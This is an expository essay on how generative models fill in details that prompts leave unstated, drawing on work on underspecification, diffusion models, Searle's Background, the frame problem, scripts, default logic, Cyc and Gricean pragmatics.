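# How generative models fill in what a request leaves unsaid

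## What a request leaves unsaid

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, video or actions on a computer in response to a request, such as an image prompt, a question or a task. The request is almost always far smaller than the output. Given the four-word prompt "a family eating dinner", a text-to-image model typically produces an image of about a million pixels. That image has to show a particular number of people, of particular ages, eating particular food in a room with a particular look.

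The person who typed the prompt mentioned none of this. She also didn't mention that each hand joins an arm, that the food goes to the mouth, or that people get it there with fingers, chopsticks or forks. Some of these things never crossed her mind, though she would notice at once if the picture got them wrong. These are default assumptions, meaning that the requester takes them to hold unless told otherwise and so does not state them.

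*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) lists details that scene descriptions usually omit. They rarely mention that people are wearing clothes or where the light comes from. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies a knife or a similar tool. How to depict "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet" depends on where she lives, and "a man counting money in a car" involves banknotes, licence plates and the side the steering wheel is on, all of which institutions regulate. Descriptions also omit properties of the picture itself, such as whether it is a photograph or a woodcut, which lens was used and the height of the viewpoint.

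That inventory groups gaps by subject matter, but how widely a default holds and who could know it are more useful for working out what a model should do about each gap.

### Three kinds of default

A hidden constraint is a default assumption that, if broken, makes some outputs wrong or useless. The clearest example of one that holds almost everywhere is that people have whole bodies. Diners in Lagos, Osaka and Lyon nearly all have hands attached to their arms, so a picture with a detached hand on the table is wrong for anyone who didn't ask for one. Image models have a long record of such anatomical errors.

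Cutlery is a typical feature that varies with place and situation. Fingers, chopsticks and forks are each the ordinary way to eat for a great many people, so the four words do not show which one applies, but a little more detail about the place or the dish often does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates how much the situation can change a default. "I ordered filet mignon" leaves open whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. A customer who gets it raw in a restaurant will protest that this is not what he meant, but he will not protest at the butcher's.

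The requester also has personal preferences. Perhaps she wants a watercolour, or two children at the table because she has two children. A model can't infer these preferences from general knowledge about dinners. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, met the same problem when they compiled requirements for language models explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They remark that no task has a fixed set of requirements, because developers differ in their priorities, and they kept any candidate requirement that at least one of three annotators thought important.

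Part of this sorting goes back to Minsky (1974), who proposed in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* that people understand a new situation by retrieving a "frame" from memory, a structure for a stereotyped scene such as a child's birthday party. The top levels of a frame are fixed and contain whatever is always true of the scene. The lower levels have slots, normally filled with default contents that can easily be replaced by anything that fits the present case better. Minsky thought that people who hear "John kicked the ball" can hardly help imagining a ball of a particular size, colour and weight. In a frame for dinner, the bodies would be in the fixed part and the forks in a slot.

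A model can't assume that every human figure has a whole body. A picture of the Venus de Milo should show no arms, even though the prompt doesn't mention them, while a picture of "an ancient marble statue" could show a statue with or without arms. If the request is for a family eating dinner under an armless statue, the statue should have no arms and the people should have both of theirs. The assumption of a whole body is very strong for living people and fairly weak for old marble statues, but even in the family scene, a requester may want a father who has lost an arm.

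The sorting still works with two changes. First, it applies to a default in a particular situation, not to a feature such as "arms" by itself. Second, a near-universal constraint differs from a typical feature in how hard it is to override. Minsky's fixed top level is too rigid because a single word in the prompt, or the name of one famous statue, can override even a near-universal constraint.

### Underspecification, ambiguity, vagueness and missing facts

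A request is underspecified when several materially different outputs would satisfy it as worded. By that definition, nearly every request is underspecified. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, recall the argument that leaving things unsaid makes language efficient, because listeners can infer meaning with less effort than speakers need to spell it out. People leave details out even when their task is to include them all. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to reproduce a fully specified instruction through a chat interface and conveyed all of it 34% of the time.

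Yang and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a prompt is underspecified only if it omits something essential. That suits developers who want a list of things to fix, but it is harder to apply to the dinner picture, because whether the forks are essential depends on who is asking.

A word or sentence is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "Bat", for example, can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. In the encyclopedia's example of underspecification, by contrast, a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The words are clear but don't specify which sister. LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity* gives a test for telling the two apart. "John is my cousin, and so is Mary" is acceptable, so "cousin" has a single meaning that leaves the person's sex open. "John saw her duck, and so did Bill" cannot mean that John saw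 a bird while Bill saw a woman lower her head, because "duck" has two meanings and the speaker has to use the same one for both men.

A word is vague when its meaning has no sharp boundary. "Bald" has one meaning, but for some men there is no definite answer to whether they are bald, however carefully one counts their hairs.

When a request is missing a fact, its wording is clear and it has an exact answer, but nobody can work out that answer until the fact is supplied. Suppose someone asks what each person owes for a 90-euro dinner but doesn't say how many people ate. Knowing the number would settle the question, which is how a missing fact differs from vagueness. LibreTexts quotes the linguist Brendan Gillon: "Vagueness is not alleviated by the growth of knowledge, ignorance is."

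*QuestBench* (2025) is a set of reasoning tasks for language models, each lacking one necessary fact. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend this to problems that lack several facts. They measure the gap by *k*, the smallest number of further facts that together are sure to determine the answer. Suppose an animal can swim and must be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will always identify it, and no smaller set of facts will, so *k* is 3. One question may still be enough, since an animal with gills must be the shark. Both works call this "underspecification", which is awkward for anyone reading across fields, because the word covers gaps that need different remedies. A guess about the forks is usually fine, but a guess about the number of diners gives a wrong bill.

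Ambiguity and underspecification overlap more than these examples suggest. Wildenburg and colleagues count every ambiguous sentence as underspecified, since something outside the sentence has to settle the reading. But "bat" has only a few possible meanings, while some phrases have too many to list. *Indefeasible Semantics and Defeasible Pragmatics* gives the example of an elephant pen, which might be a pen in the shape of an elephant, a pen with elephants printed on it, a pen with a toy elephant glued to the top, or the pen the speaker found while pretending to be an elephant. Most of what "a family eating dinner" leaves out is open-ended in the same way.

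### How a model turns a request into an output

A generative model amounts to a probability distribution, p(output | request), which gives the probability of each possible output given the request. Training shapes the distribution from a great many examples (pictures with captions, for an image model), and generating means drawing a sample from it. Write *u* for the way the family gets food to their mouths. Then

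$$p(\text{image} \mid \text{request}) = \sum_{u} p(u \mid \text{request})\; p(\text{image} \mid u, \text{request}).$$

The sum runs over fingers, chopsticks, forks and so on. Each picture will show a specific choice even though the prompt leaves it open. If forks have 80% of the probability, about eight pictures in ten will show forks. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that a model is likely to revert to correlations in its training data when a prompt is underspecified.

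Text can leave out more than a picture can, since a story about a family dinner need never mention cutlery. Pictures can still leave some details unspecified. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest blurring what the prompt does not mention, or turning a figure away from the viewer. But a blur is also a way of filling the gap, and few people who ask for a picture of a family dinner want the diners facing away.

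A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on the request and the text so far. Once it has written "chopsticks", later sentences will tend to agree with that choice. The model doesn't have to flag that it has filled a gap. Wildenburg and colleagues tested openly available models from 2023 and earlier on sentences such as "The bag is on the chair. It is green", where a careful reader cannot tell which thing is green. The models treated such sentences much like their more specific versions, with little sign of uncertainty. Wildenburg and colleagues argue that a model should ideally have no bias toward a default reading. That seems right for the bag and the chair, but someone who requests a picture of diners wants the model to assume that each has two arms.

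A text-to-image model has two main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a second network makes the picture under their influence. In the widespread design called diffusion, that network works by removing noise. During training, developers take a picture z₀ (in practice a compressed version of it), mix it with random noise ε to get

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon,$$

and train the network to predict ε from the mixture, the noise level and the encoded prompt. To generate, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise, over and over, until a picture remains. For "a photo of flowers", as Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, point out, the colour, shape and background have to come from the random noise and from patterns the network has learned.

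These details take shape at different stages. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the internal activity of an image model partway through its 28 denoising steps. At step 6, when the picture was still a blur, the language model could already answer questions about object placement, lighting and viewpoint well. It became much better at textures, clothing, colours and the number of objects at later steps. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) found a similar order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs: the broad choice between vehicle and animal comes first, and by the time the particular animal is settled, the noise has dropped by roughly half. According to Premkumar (2025), in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion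 Models*, the prompt shapes the content of the scene early on, and its influence fades as the fine detail comes in. So the seating at the dinner table is probably fixed well before the pattern on the tablecloth.

Preference training can also change a model's defaults. Developers collect judgements of the model's outputs and train it to make the preferred kind more likely. This is part of post-training, the stage after a model has learned from raw examples. Yang and colleagues left requirements out of prompts and checked whether language models met them anyway. The models did so almost without fail (at least 98% accuracy) for 41.1% of the omitted requirements. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as a weather warning for travellers. Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training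 has built in the format requirements because so many users want them. Later training can also weaken such defaults. Between two 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the tendency to produce skimmable text without being asked fell by 48%.

The other step is prompt expansion, in which a language model rewrites a short prompt into a detailed one before the image model sees it. The model still has to fill in what the request left out, but it does so in text that a person can read. Valerio, Bordalo and colleagues (2023), in *Transferring Visual Attributes from Natural Language to Verified Image Generation*, built an early version for recipes and how-to articles. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), the language model has to add specifics beyond the prompt and give a reason for each, so that a second model trained on its output does not learn to add details at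 random.

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) treats this filling-in as an error. It uses the term "attribute hallucination" for a property in a picture that the prompt did not imply, as when "a doctor" comes out male and in a white coat, or "a wedding cake" comes out tall, tiered and white. Taken literally, the definition covers almost every picture, since a cake has to have some colour. A white cake is a reasonable guess for a single request, but the objection is much stronger when a model gives everyone a white cake, because that imposes one culture's template on all of them.

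### Three demands on a model

First, a model should fill in sensible defaults for whatever a request leaves out. If the request is for a scene of people dining, the model should give them whole bodies, something to eat with, and a room to sit in without being asked.

A model should also drop a default when the words or the situation show that it does not hold. The prompt "a family eating dinner with their fingers" rules out forks explicitly, and a request for a picture for an Ethiopian restaurant's menu rules them out by context. Strong defaults are harder to drop. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes. One leaves an attribute of a person open, one asks for the stereotypical attribute, and one asks for its opposite. In scenes where the image model Qwen-Image always produced the stereotype when the attribute was left open, it followed 97%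 of requests for the stereotype and 54% of requests against it. Asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every sample. Dai and colleagues picked scenes where the model already leaned toward the stereotype, so the figures measure how hard a strong default is to shift, not how common such defaults are.

The last demand is that a model avoid over-realization, which is showing something only because the prompt mentioned it, in a way the prompt did not call for. An image of "a family eating dinner after a day at the beach" might include sunburn and wet hair, but sand on the dining room floor or surf behind the chairs would be over-realization. One of the texts that Valerio and colleagues wanted to illustrate explains how buying shares can help a reader "build a nest egg", and a good illustration of it contains no eggs. This demand is in tension with the previous one,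 because a model has to give a single word more weight to get the woman mover right and less weight to get the nest egg right.

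## Why the assumptions cannot all be written down

The American philosopher John Searle argued that no one could finish listing the assumptions behind a request. To avoid a bad picture of a family dinner, a requester could add to the prompt that every diner has two arms, that each arm ends in a hand and that the food goes into the mouth, but other assumptions would remain unstated. Recanati (2002), in *The Limits of Expressibility*, quotes Searle's example of a customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes. The customer takes it for granted, without saying so, that the waiter won't deliver the meal to his house, stuff it into his pockets or spread it over his head. He also doesn't say that the steak must not be encased in concrete, but a waiter who brought it that way would not have done what he asked.

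Searle called such default assumptions the Background. Searle's *Literal meaning* (1978) and *The Background of Meaning* (1980) contain the argument, which comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A sentence settles what would make it true, or what would count as obeying it, only against assumptions that it does not express.
2. Those assumptions have no fixed limit.
3. Any wording that states one of them relies on further assumptions.
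4. So no finite wording removes the need for a background.

### Does a sentence need a background?

Searle argues that the literal meaning of a sentence depends on background assumptions, and his evidence comes largely from the verb "cut". Someone told to cut the grass has not obeyed if they stab it with a knife, nor has someone told to cut the cake if they run a lawnmower over it. Yet the verb seems to have the same meaning in both orders. Searle gives a sentence, repeated in Itani (1996), *What is the Literal Meaning of a Sentence?*, about a new machine that can cut grass, hair, cakes, skin and cloth. The sentence sounds normal, which it could not if "cut" had a separate meaning for each object, in the way that "duck" has several meanings.

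The right way to cut something also changes with the situation. Workers at a firm that sells turf in strips cut grass by slicing it. Most people told to "cut the sand" would have no idea what to do until someone described a situation in which the request made sense. According to Searle, even the meaning of "the cat is on the mat" depends on the situation. If the cat and the mat are floating in outer space, where there is no up or down, it is hard to know whether the sentence is true.

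The linguist and philosopher Jerrold Katz replied that a sentence has a meaning independent of any context. His test, as quoted in *The Anonymous Letter Situation*, is to imagine a letter that contains one sentence and no clue about who sent it or why. The sentence's meaning is whatever an ideal speaker would understand from the letter. Someone who gets an anonymous "Cut the grass" understands a good deal, even without knowing whether to mow or slice. On Katz's view, knowing which to do is knowledge about lawns, not English. The philosopher Emma Borg takes a similar view of Searle's "John cut the sun", which *Two kinds of knowledge about truth conditions* discusses. She holds that a competent speaker who understands the parts of the sentence understands the whole, however odd it is.

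Itani thinks Katz and Searle describe different stages of understanding. A listener first decodes what the grammar provides, which is Katz's meaning, and then uses the context to turn it into something that can be true or false, which is Searle's. Both are necessary. When two boys each say "I'm bigger than you", their sentences have the same grammatical meaning, but the boys are disagreeing. And if a man answers a question about his stammer by reciting "Peter Piper picked a peck of pickled pepper", his sentence has a meaning even though he isn't using it to tell anyone about peppers.

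This seems right, but Searle's argument still holds for requests. Katz may be correct about what "cut the grass" means, but a gardener still has to know whether to use a mower to carry out the request.

Katz also held that some other sentence could express, without the context, whatever a speaker means in a particular context. In his example, people say "Thank God, he's gone" only because it would be tedious to say that the man who just asked the stupid question about the mental and the physical has left the room. If Katz were right, Searle's conclusion would fail. But the long version still depends on context for "just" and "the room", and a stranger who received it in an anonymous letter would not know which room was meant or when the man left.

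### Is there no end to the list?

Searle argues that the list of assumptions is unlimited because anyone can go on adding to it. His argument is weakened by the fact that many of the additions are versions of the same thing, so two general clauses can cover an endless list of mishaps. The first, that the customer can eat the steak, rules out a steak in concrete, a petrified steak and a steak made of wax. If the second says that the steak must arrive on a plate on his table, it can't be delivered to his house, his pockets or the top of his head.

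A general clause covers so many cases only because it relies on the reader's judgement about each, so the difficulty returns when someone has to apply it. The reader must decide, for example, whether the customer can eat a raw steak or one that the chef has already chewed, and whether the plate has to be within reach and the right way up. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that stating one assumption brings in others.

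Searle supports that claim with examples rather than a proof, but it is hard to think of a wording it doesn't apply to. In 1969 he had defended the principle that "whatever can be meant can be said", and he later denied that the Background conflicted with it. Recanati considers several ways to reconcile the principle with the Background. One is that a speaker can put any particular assumption into words, but not all of them at once. Recanati doubts that this rescues Searle's original use of the principle. It is still a fair description of requests, since a requester can always add the assumption she is worried about.

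The examples don't show that the newly added assumptions matter as much as the old ones. Once the customer has specified a hot, freshly cooked steak on a plate in front of him, the remaining misunderstandings are far-fetched. A finite list may therefore be enough for a practical purpose, even though it still relies on an unstated background.

A written list of assumptions is sometimes enough. In *Circumscription*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, discusses an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He explains that a programmer can describe each position by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and should end at 000. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, and a program can find a solution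 that takes 11 crossings without any information about what a river is.

McCarthy imagines giving the English version of the puzzle to a dunce, who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If McCarthy forbids bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When McCarthy gives up and tells him the solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it. People who enjoy puzzles accept the convention that nothing relevant exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or common sense implies. McCarthy points out that someone who met these six travellers at a real river would treat the absence of a bridge as only a hypothesis.

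The necessary length of the list also depends on who carries out the request. Nobody tells a waiter to keep concrete out of the food, because no waiter is likely to put it in. An image model that often draws hands with six fingers may need a warning about fingers. To keep the list short, a requester has to know which mistakes are likely, and with an unfamiliar model she often doesn't.

### The frame problem and the qualification problem

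Early AI programs had only the facts that somebody had typed in, so researchers couldn't count on them to supply anything left unsaid. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in formal logic that a person who looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it will get into conversation. The proof failed because nothing in the premises guaranteed that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home.

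A programmer could write down every fact that each action leaves unchanged, but with *n* actions and *m* facts that can change, the program might need *mn* statements of the form "this action does not change that fact". For 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that is 100,000 statements, nearly all of them too obvious for anyone to say aloud. The frame problem, which is distinct from Minsky's frames, is how to represent what stays the same after an action without listing it all. The same problem arises in picture editing, where someone who asks for a blue tablecloth assumes, without saying so, that the diners' faces will not change.

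The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that must be true for an action to succeed. A plan to look up someone's number in the phone book and call them fails if somebody has torn out the page or inked over the number, if the telephone system is down, or if the other person has suddenly fallen ill. McCarthy later gave the example of crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. A programmer can keep adding conditions to a rule for either action until it is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

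Both problems are practical versions of Searle's. The frame problem is easier to handle, because the single sentence "everything else stays as it was" is nearly always close to true. No comparable sentence would let a program identify which of the world's countless facts would stop a boat.

### Frames and scripts

One response was to store the assumptions in bundles, as in Minsky's frames. A program checks the retrieved frame against the scene, and if they don't match, it takes a replacement from a network of related frames. Minsky admitted that how to attach conditions to a frame's slots was not obvious, though he had written as if it were.

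Roger Schank and Robert Abelson applied the idea to sequences of events. Their 1975 paper *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* introduced the "script", a standard chain of actions for a familiar situation. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand*, also from 1975, gives a script for restaurants. Its roles are customer, waitress, chef and cashier, and its four scenes are entering, ordering, eating and leaving. Each action makes the next one possible. Only eating and paying are essential, and the other actions allow alternatives, such as picking up the food oneself in a cafeteria.

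If a story mentions that John ordered a hamburger and found it tasteless, a program with this script can fill in that he sat down and that someone brought the food. It can also make sense of "the waitress" when the story has not mentioned one. Schank and Abelson's program, SAM, read a story in which John went to a restaurant, sat down, got mad and left. Its paraphrase added that he had been hungry and that no waiter had come to the table. The missing waiter is a sensible guess at why he got mad, but the story would fit just as well if he had quarrelled with someone on the phone.

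People do seem to share such scripts. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, asked students at Stanford to list about 20 things people generally do in various situations. The 33 who described a meal at a fancy restaurant mentioned 730 actions in total, and all but four of those were mentioned by more than one student. In other experiments, readers tended to confuse actions stated in a story with actions the script only implied. The students were a uniform group, though, and agreement about restaurants would probably be lower among people who eat out in different countries.

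Bower and colleagues had difficulty getting students to state the obvious. When they first asked for a "completely common, boring story" about a lecture, the students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures. Even with better instructions, students wrote that someone ate his soup without mentioning that he dipped the spoon, lifted it and put it in his mouth. A generated picture of a dinner can easily get details of that kind wrong.

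Scripts also have to start at the right moment and stop when they don't apply. "Fuel oil was delivered to the restaurant" mentions a restaurant, but it shouldn't start the restaurant script, because nobody is about to order. No script covers Schank's story of John, who wanted to become chief supervisor at the plant and went to get some arsenic. A reader has to work out John's plan from general knowledge about ambition and poison.

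### Default logic

Raymond Reiter gave defaults a precise logical form. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treats conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. A rule for hands would look like this:

$$\frac{\text{Person}(x) \;:\; \text{TwoHands}(x)}{\text{TwoHands}(x)}$$

The prerequisite, to the left of the colon, must already be among the program's beliefs. The justification, to the right, only has to be consistent with them. The conclusion is below the line. In English, if *x* is a person, and it is consistent to suppose that *x* has two hands, the program concludes that *x* has two hands.

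Suppose a program knows only that Ana is a person. Nothing it knows rules out her having two hands, so it concludes that she has two. It then learns that Ana has lost her left hand, and it also has a rule that anyone who has lost a hand does not have two. Supposing that she has two hands would now cause a contradiction. The default no longer applies and the program drops its conclusion, although Ana is still a person and the default itself has not changed. (Even the rule about losing a hand has exceptions, since surgeons can transplant hands.)

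Ordinary logic cannot do this. If a conclusion *q* follows from a set of facts *A*, and *B* contains all of *A* and more, then *q* also follows from *B*:

$$\text{if } A \vdash q \text{ and } A \subseteq B, \text{ then } B \vdash q.$$

The old proof is still valid because the facts it used are still there. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and they call logics like Reiter's, in which new facts can remove old conclusions, non-monotonic. McCarthy's own method, circumscription, is also non-monotonic. It assumes that the only things preventing the use of the boat are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If those facts come to include a leak, and already include that leaks sink boats, the conclusion that the boat can be used no longer follows.

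Defaults can also conflict. Suppose the program also has a rule that patients at a clinic for hand prostheses normally do not have two hands. Its only facts about Ben are that he is a person and a patient at the clinic. If it applies the general rule first, it concludes that Ben has two hands, which blocks the clinic rule. Applying the clinic rule first leads to the opposite conclusion and blocks the general rule. Reiter's logic allows both results, called extensions, and does not rank them.

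When two rules conflict, a common remedy is to prefer the more specific one. The clinic's patients are a small subset of all people, so the clinic rule should take precedence. This doesn't help when neither group contains the other. People in Osaka usually eat dinner with chopsticks, and people eating pizza usually use their fingers. Most people would expect a family eating pizza in Osaka to use their fingers, because the dish matters more than the city, but somebody would have to write that assumption down too.

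Work on the frame problem ran into the same kind of conflict. In a 1985 note, McCarthy agreed that non-monotonic reasoning, in which facts persist by default unless something changes them, had "essentially solved" the problem in its narrow form. A year later, two researchers at Yale published a counterexample. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. The gun should stay loaded during the wait, so Fred should die. But a logic that only minimizes changes also permits a story in which the gun unloads itself and Fred survives, because only one fact changes unexpectedly in that story too. Later systems avoid this by representing what causes what.

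McCarthy did not think probabilities would have been simpler, because people think of the ordinary crossing before a bridge or a sea monster occurs to them, and so have no list of possibilities to which they could attach probabilities. This objection has less force against a modern generative model, which learns a distribution over outputs without anyone having to list them. But with Reiter's program, one can identify the rule that gave Ana two hands and the fact that would cancel it, while an image model has no separate rule for hands that its developers could look up.

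### Cyc

None of these formalisms provides the knowledge itself. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project in Texas to write that knowledge out by hand. His staff entered statements in a formal language, for example that people stop buying things once they have died. Cyc treats most of its statements as defaults and weighs the arguments for and against a conclusion. The staff also sorted statements into contexts called "microtheories", so that vampires could exist in a context about Dracula but not in one about biology.

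In 1986 Lenat estimated that completing Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the late 2010s it held roughly 25 million rules and facts, had taken more than a thousand person-years, and was still being expanded. We would expect this if Searle is right that the list of assumptions has no fixed limit. But the list could also be very long and still finite, and many of Cyc's entries concern particular people and places that no ordinary speaker takes for granted.

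Lenat had hoped that Cyc would soon contain enough knowledge to learn most of the rest from text, but it continued to depend heavily on hand-written entries. It had some commercial uses but never became the common foundation for AI programs that he had planned. Most researchers turned to systems that learn from large collections of text. Shortly before his death in 2023, Lenat proposed combining the two approaches and using Cyc to check the reasoning of language models.

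## How listeners recover what was not said

The waiter in Searle's example doesn't need a full list of assumptions because he knows how restaurants work and expects customers to choose their words sensibly. For example, he expects a customer who wants his steak in concrete to say so. Philosophers and linguists have studied the expectation that speakers choose their words sensibly since the 1960s, and psychologists have since measured some of its effects.

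### Grice's maxims

The idea goes back to lectures that the British philosopher Paul Grice gave at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, imagines a driver beside a stranded car who tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol. The passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but his answer would be irrelevant if he thought it was shut, so the driver can infer that he thinks the garage is open, or at least may be. Grice coined the word "implicature" for what a speaker communicates in this way without saying it.

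The driver is relying on Grice's Cooperative Principle, that people normally contribute what the purpose of the conversation calls for at that point. Grice divided it into four groups of maxims. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). The two maxims of Quantity are to be as informative as the conversation requires and to be no more informative than that. Grice thought people expect the same of each other when they aren't talking. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

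The second half of Quantity explains why speakers omit the obvious. A listener who already assumes that the diners have hands learns nothing from being told so. Grice wasn't sure that this half belonged on the list, since saying too much might only waste time, and the maxim of relevance might already cover it. But he noticed that extra information could mislead, because hearers may think it was included for a particular reason.

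The first half lets listeners draw conclusions from an omission. If someone mentions that a man went into a house yesterday and found a tortoise inside the front door, the listener will assume that the house was not the man's own, because the speaker would normally have said if it were. But "I broke a finger yesterday" suggests that the finger was the speaker's own. Both sentences use "a", so the difference comes from what listeners know about houses and fingers.

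Many default assumptions are not implicatures in Grice's sense. A speaker implicates something only if she intends the listener to think it, or is at least willing for him to think it. The woman who typed "a family eating dinner" may never have thought about how hands attach to arms. Her reader can still reason much as Grice's driver does, and infer that she doesn't want a detached hand on the table because she would have had to ask for one.

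However, Grice's reasoning can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In a standard example, "some athletes smoke" implicates that not all do, because a speaker who knew that all of them smoked would have said the more informative "all". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, "only some athletes smoke" is also more informative than "some athletes smoke", so by the same logic the speaker must think it false, which would mean that all athletes smoke. Listeners evidently compare what the speaker said with only some of the alternatives, and Grice's maxims don't determine which.

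### Cancellation as a test

A speaker can take back the suggestion about the tortoise without contradicting herself, by adding that the house was the man's own. Grice called this explicit cancellation. Similarly, "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do" is not a contradiction. The situation can also cancel an implicature, if it makes clear that the speaker isn't following the usual rules. But anyone who says "Jill is English and therefore brave", and means it literally, suggests that Jill's courage follows from her nationality, because that suggestion is part of the meaning of "therefore".

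This provides a simple way to test an assumption about a request, by adding a clause that denies it and seeing whether the result contradicts itself. "A family eating dinner; the father has one arm" is coherent, so the father having two arms was a default assumption. "A family eating dinner; nobody is eating anything" contradicts itself because the request says that the family is eating.

The cancellation test misses some implicatures and wrongly counts other things as implicatures. If a man is asked whether he drove anywhere yesterday and replies "I drove to Ithaca," he implicates that he drove somewhere, but he can't cancel that, because it follows from what he said. And a speaker who says "He went to the bank, I mean the river bank" is withdrawing one meaning of an ambiguous word, not an implicature. So the test can show that the words left something open, but not how the listener filled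 it in.

### Levinson's three heuristics

In *Presumptive Meanings* (2000), the linguist Stephen Levinson tried to state more exactly what listeners fill in. His starting point, Bultinck explains in a review of the book, is that people articulate speech about four times more slowly than they can plan or understand it. Leaving things unsaid therefore saves time, provided that speaker and listener follow the same rules of thumb.

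In another review of *Presumptive Meanings*, Green explains the three rules with Levinson's own example. There are some cones, pyramids and cubes, each red or blue, and a speaker says, "There's a blue pyramid on the red cube."

The first heuristic is "What isn't said, isn't." The listener concludes that there is no cone or red pyramid on the red cube. This only works for contrasts that are prominent in the situation, such as the shapes and colours of the blocks. A reader who applied it to everything in "a family eating dinner" would conclude that the scene has no chairs, walls or floor.

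The second heuristic is "What is simply described is stereotypically exemplified." The word "on" allows for a sheet of cardboard between the pyramid and the cube, but the speaker used the simplest description available, so the listener assumes an ordinary pyramid resting directly on the cube. Most of the defaults in a picture of a family dinner come from this heuristic. The family is awake, the food is on plates and the plates are the right way up.

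The third applies when the wording is odd. If the speaker says, "The blue cuboid block is supported by the red cube," the listener suspects that the block is not quite a cube, or that it is balanced on an edge. Similarly, "A family taking in nourishment at a raised surface" could describe an ordinary dinner, but a reader will wonder what is wrong with the dinner.

When the heuristics conflict, Levinson lets the first override the third, and the third override the second. Stereotypes therefore give way to both of the others, as a default should. But the ranking gives the wrong result for Grice's example, "He broke a finger." The sentence doesn't specify that the finger was his own, so "What isn't said, isn't" should apply and the finger should be somebody else's, yet listeners take it to be his. Levinson's rules describe three patterns well, but a listener still needs background knowledge,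 in this case about fingers, to choose between them.

### Automatic, worked out each time, or part of what the speaker says?

Levinson thinks these inferences are defaults that certain expressions generally carry, whoever is speaking, and that listeners draw unless something blocks them. He places them at a separate level, between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion.

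Sperber and Wilson's (1996) relevance theory does without that level and replaces Grice's maxims with one principle about effort and reward. An interpretation is more relevant when it lets the listener conclude more and takes less work to reach. Hearing "We are serving chicken" is more useful to a guest than "We are serving meat", and no harder to understand. On this view, a listener works out from the context, every time, what would make the remark worth his attention, rather than first filling in the stereotype and then checking whether it fits. Nobody has a unit for measuring the effort or the reward, however, so it is hard to predict which interpretation the listener will choose. The theory also has trouble explaining tact, as when parents choose the less efficient remark and tell their daughter that her clarinet recital "wasn't perfect".

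A third view counts much of the unspoken content as part of what the speaker says. In an example from the linguist Robyn Carston, a speaker says that Alice ran to the edge of the cliff and jumped. Listeners understand that she jumped off the cliff, though the sentence would also be true if she jumped on the spot. Carston calls the fuller version an "explicature", meaning something the speaker communicates explicitly with help from the context. Her best argument is that the unspoken "off the cliff" can affect the meaning of a larger sentence. "If Alice ran to the edge of the cliff and jumped ..." makes sense only if the condition includes jumping off. Recanati takes a similar view. Kent Bach agrees that this content is not an implicature, but he doesn't count it as part of what the speaker says and calls it "impliciture", with an *i*.

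The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Carston that a speaker can implicate the whole conditional, including "off", while literally saying something weaker. A speaker who knew that Alice had jumped back from the edge would be misleading people, but calling him a liar would be harsh. Someone who asked for a picture of the scene won't care much which side is right. A picture of Alice skipping at the top of the cliff is wrong whether it contradicts what the requester said or only what she implied.

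Intuition can't settle whether listeners draw these inferences by automatic default, and Katsos and Cummins, in *Pragmatics*, use this question as their main example of why experiments are needed. If "some" automatically suggested "not all", people should need extra time to set the suggestion aside. In 2004 Lewis Bott and Ira Noveck asked people whether sentences like "some elephants are mammals" were true. People who answered "false", because they had taken "some" to mean "not all", were slower, and fewer people gave that answer under time pressure. That counts against Levinson, but in 2010 Daniel Grodner and colleagues tracked where listeners were looking and found no delay in reaching the "not all" meaning.

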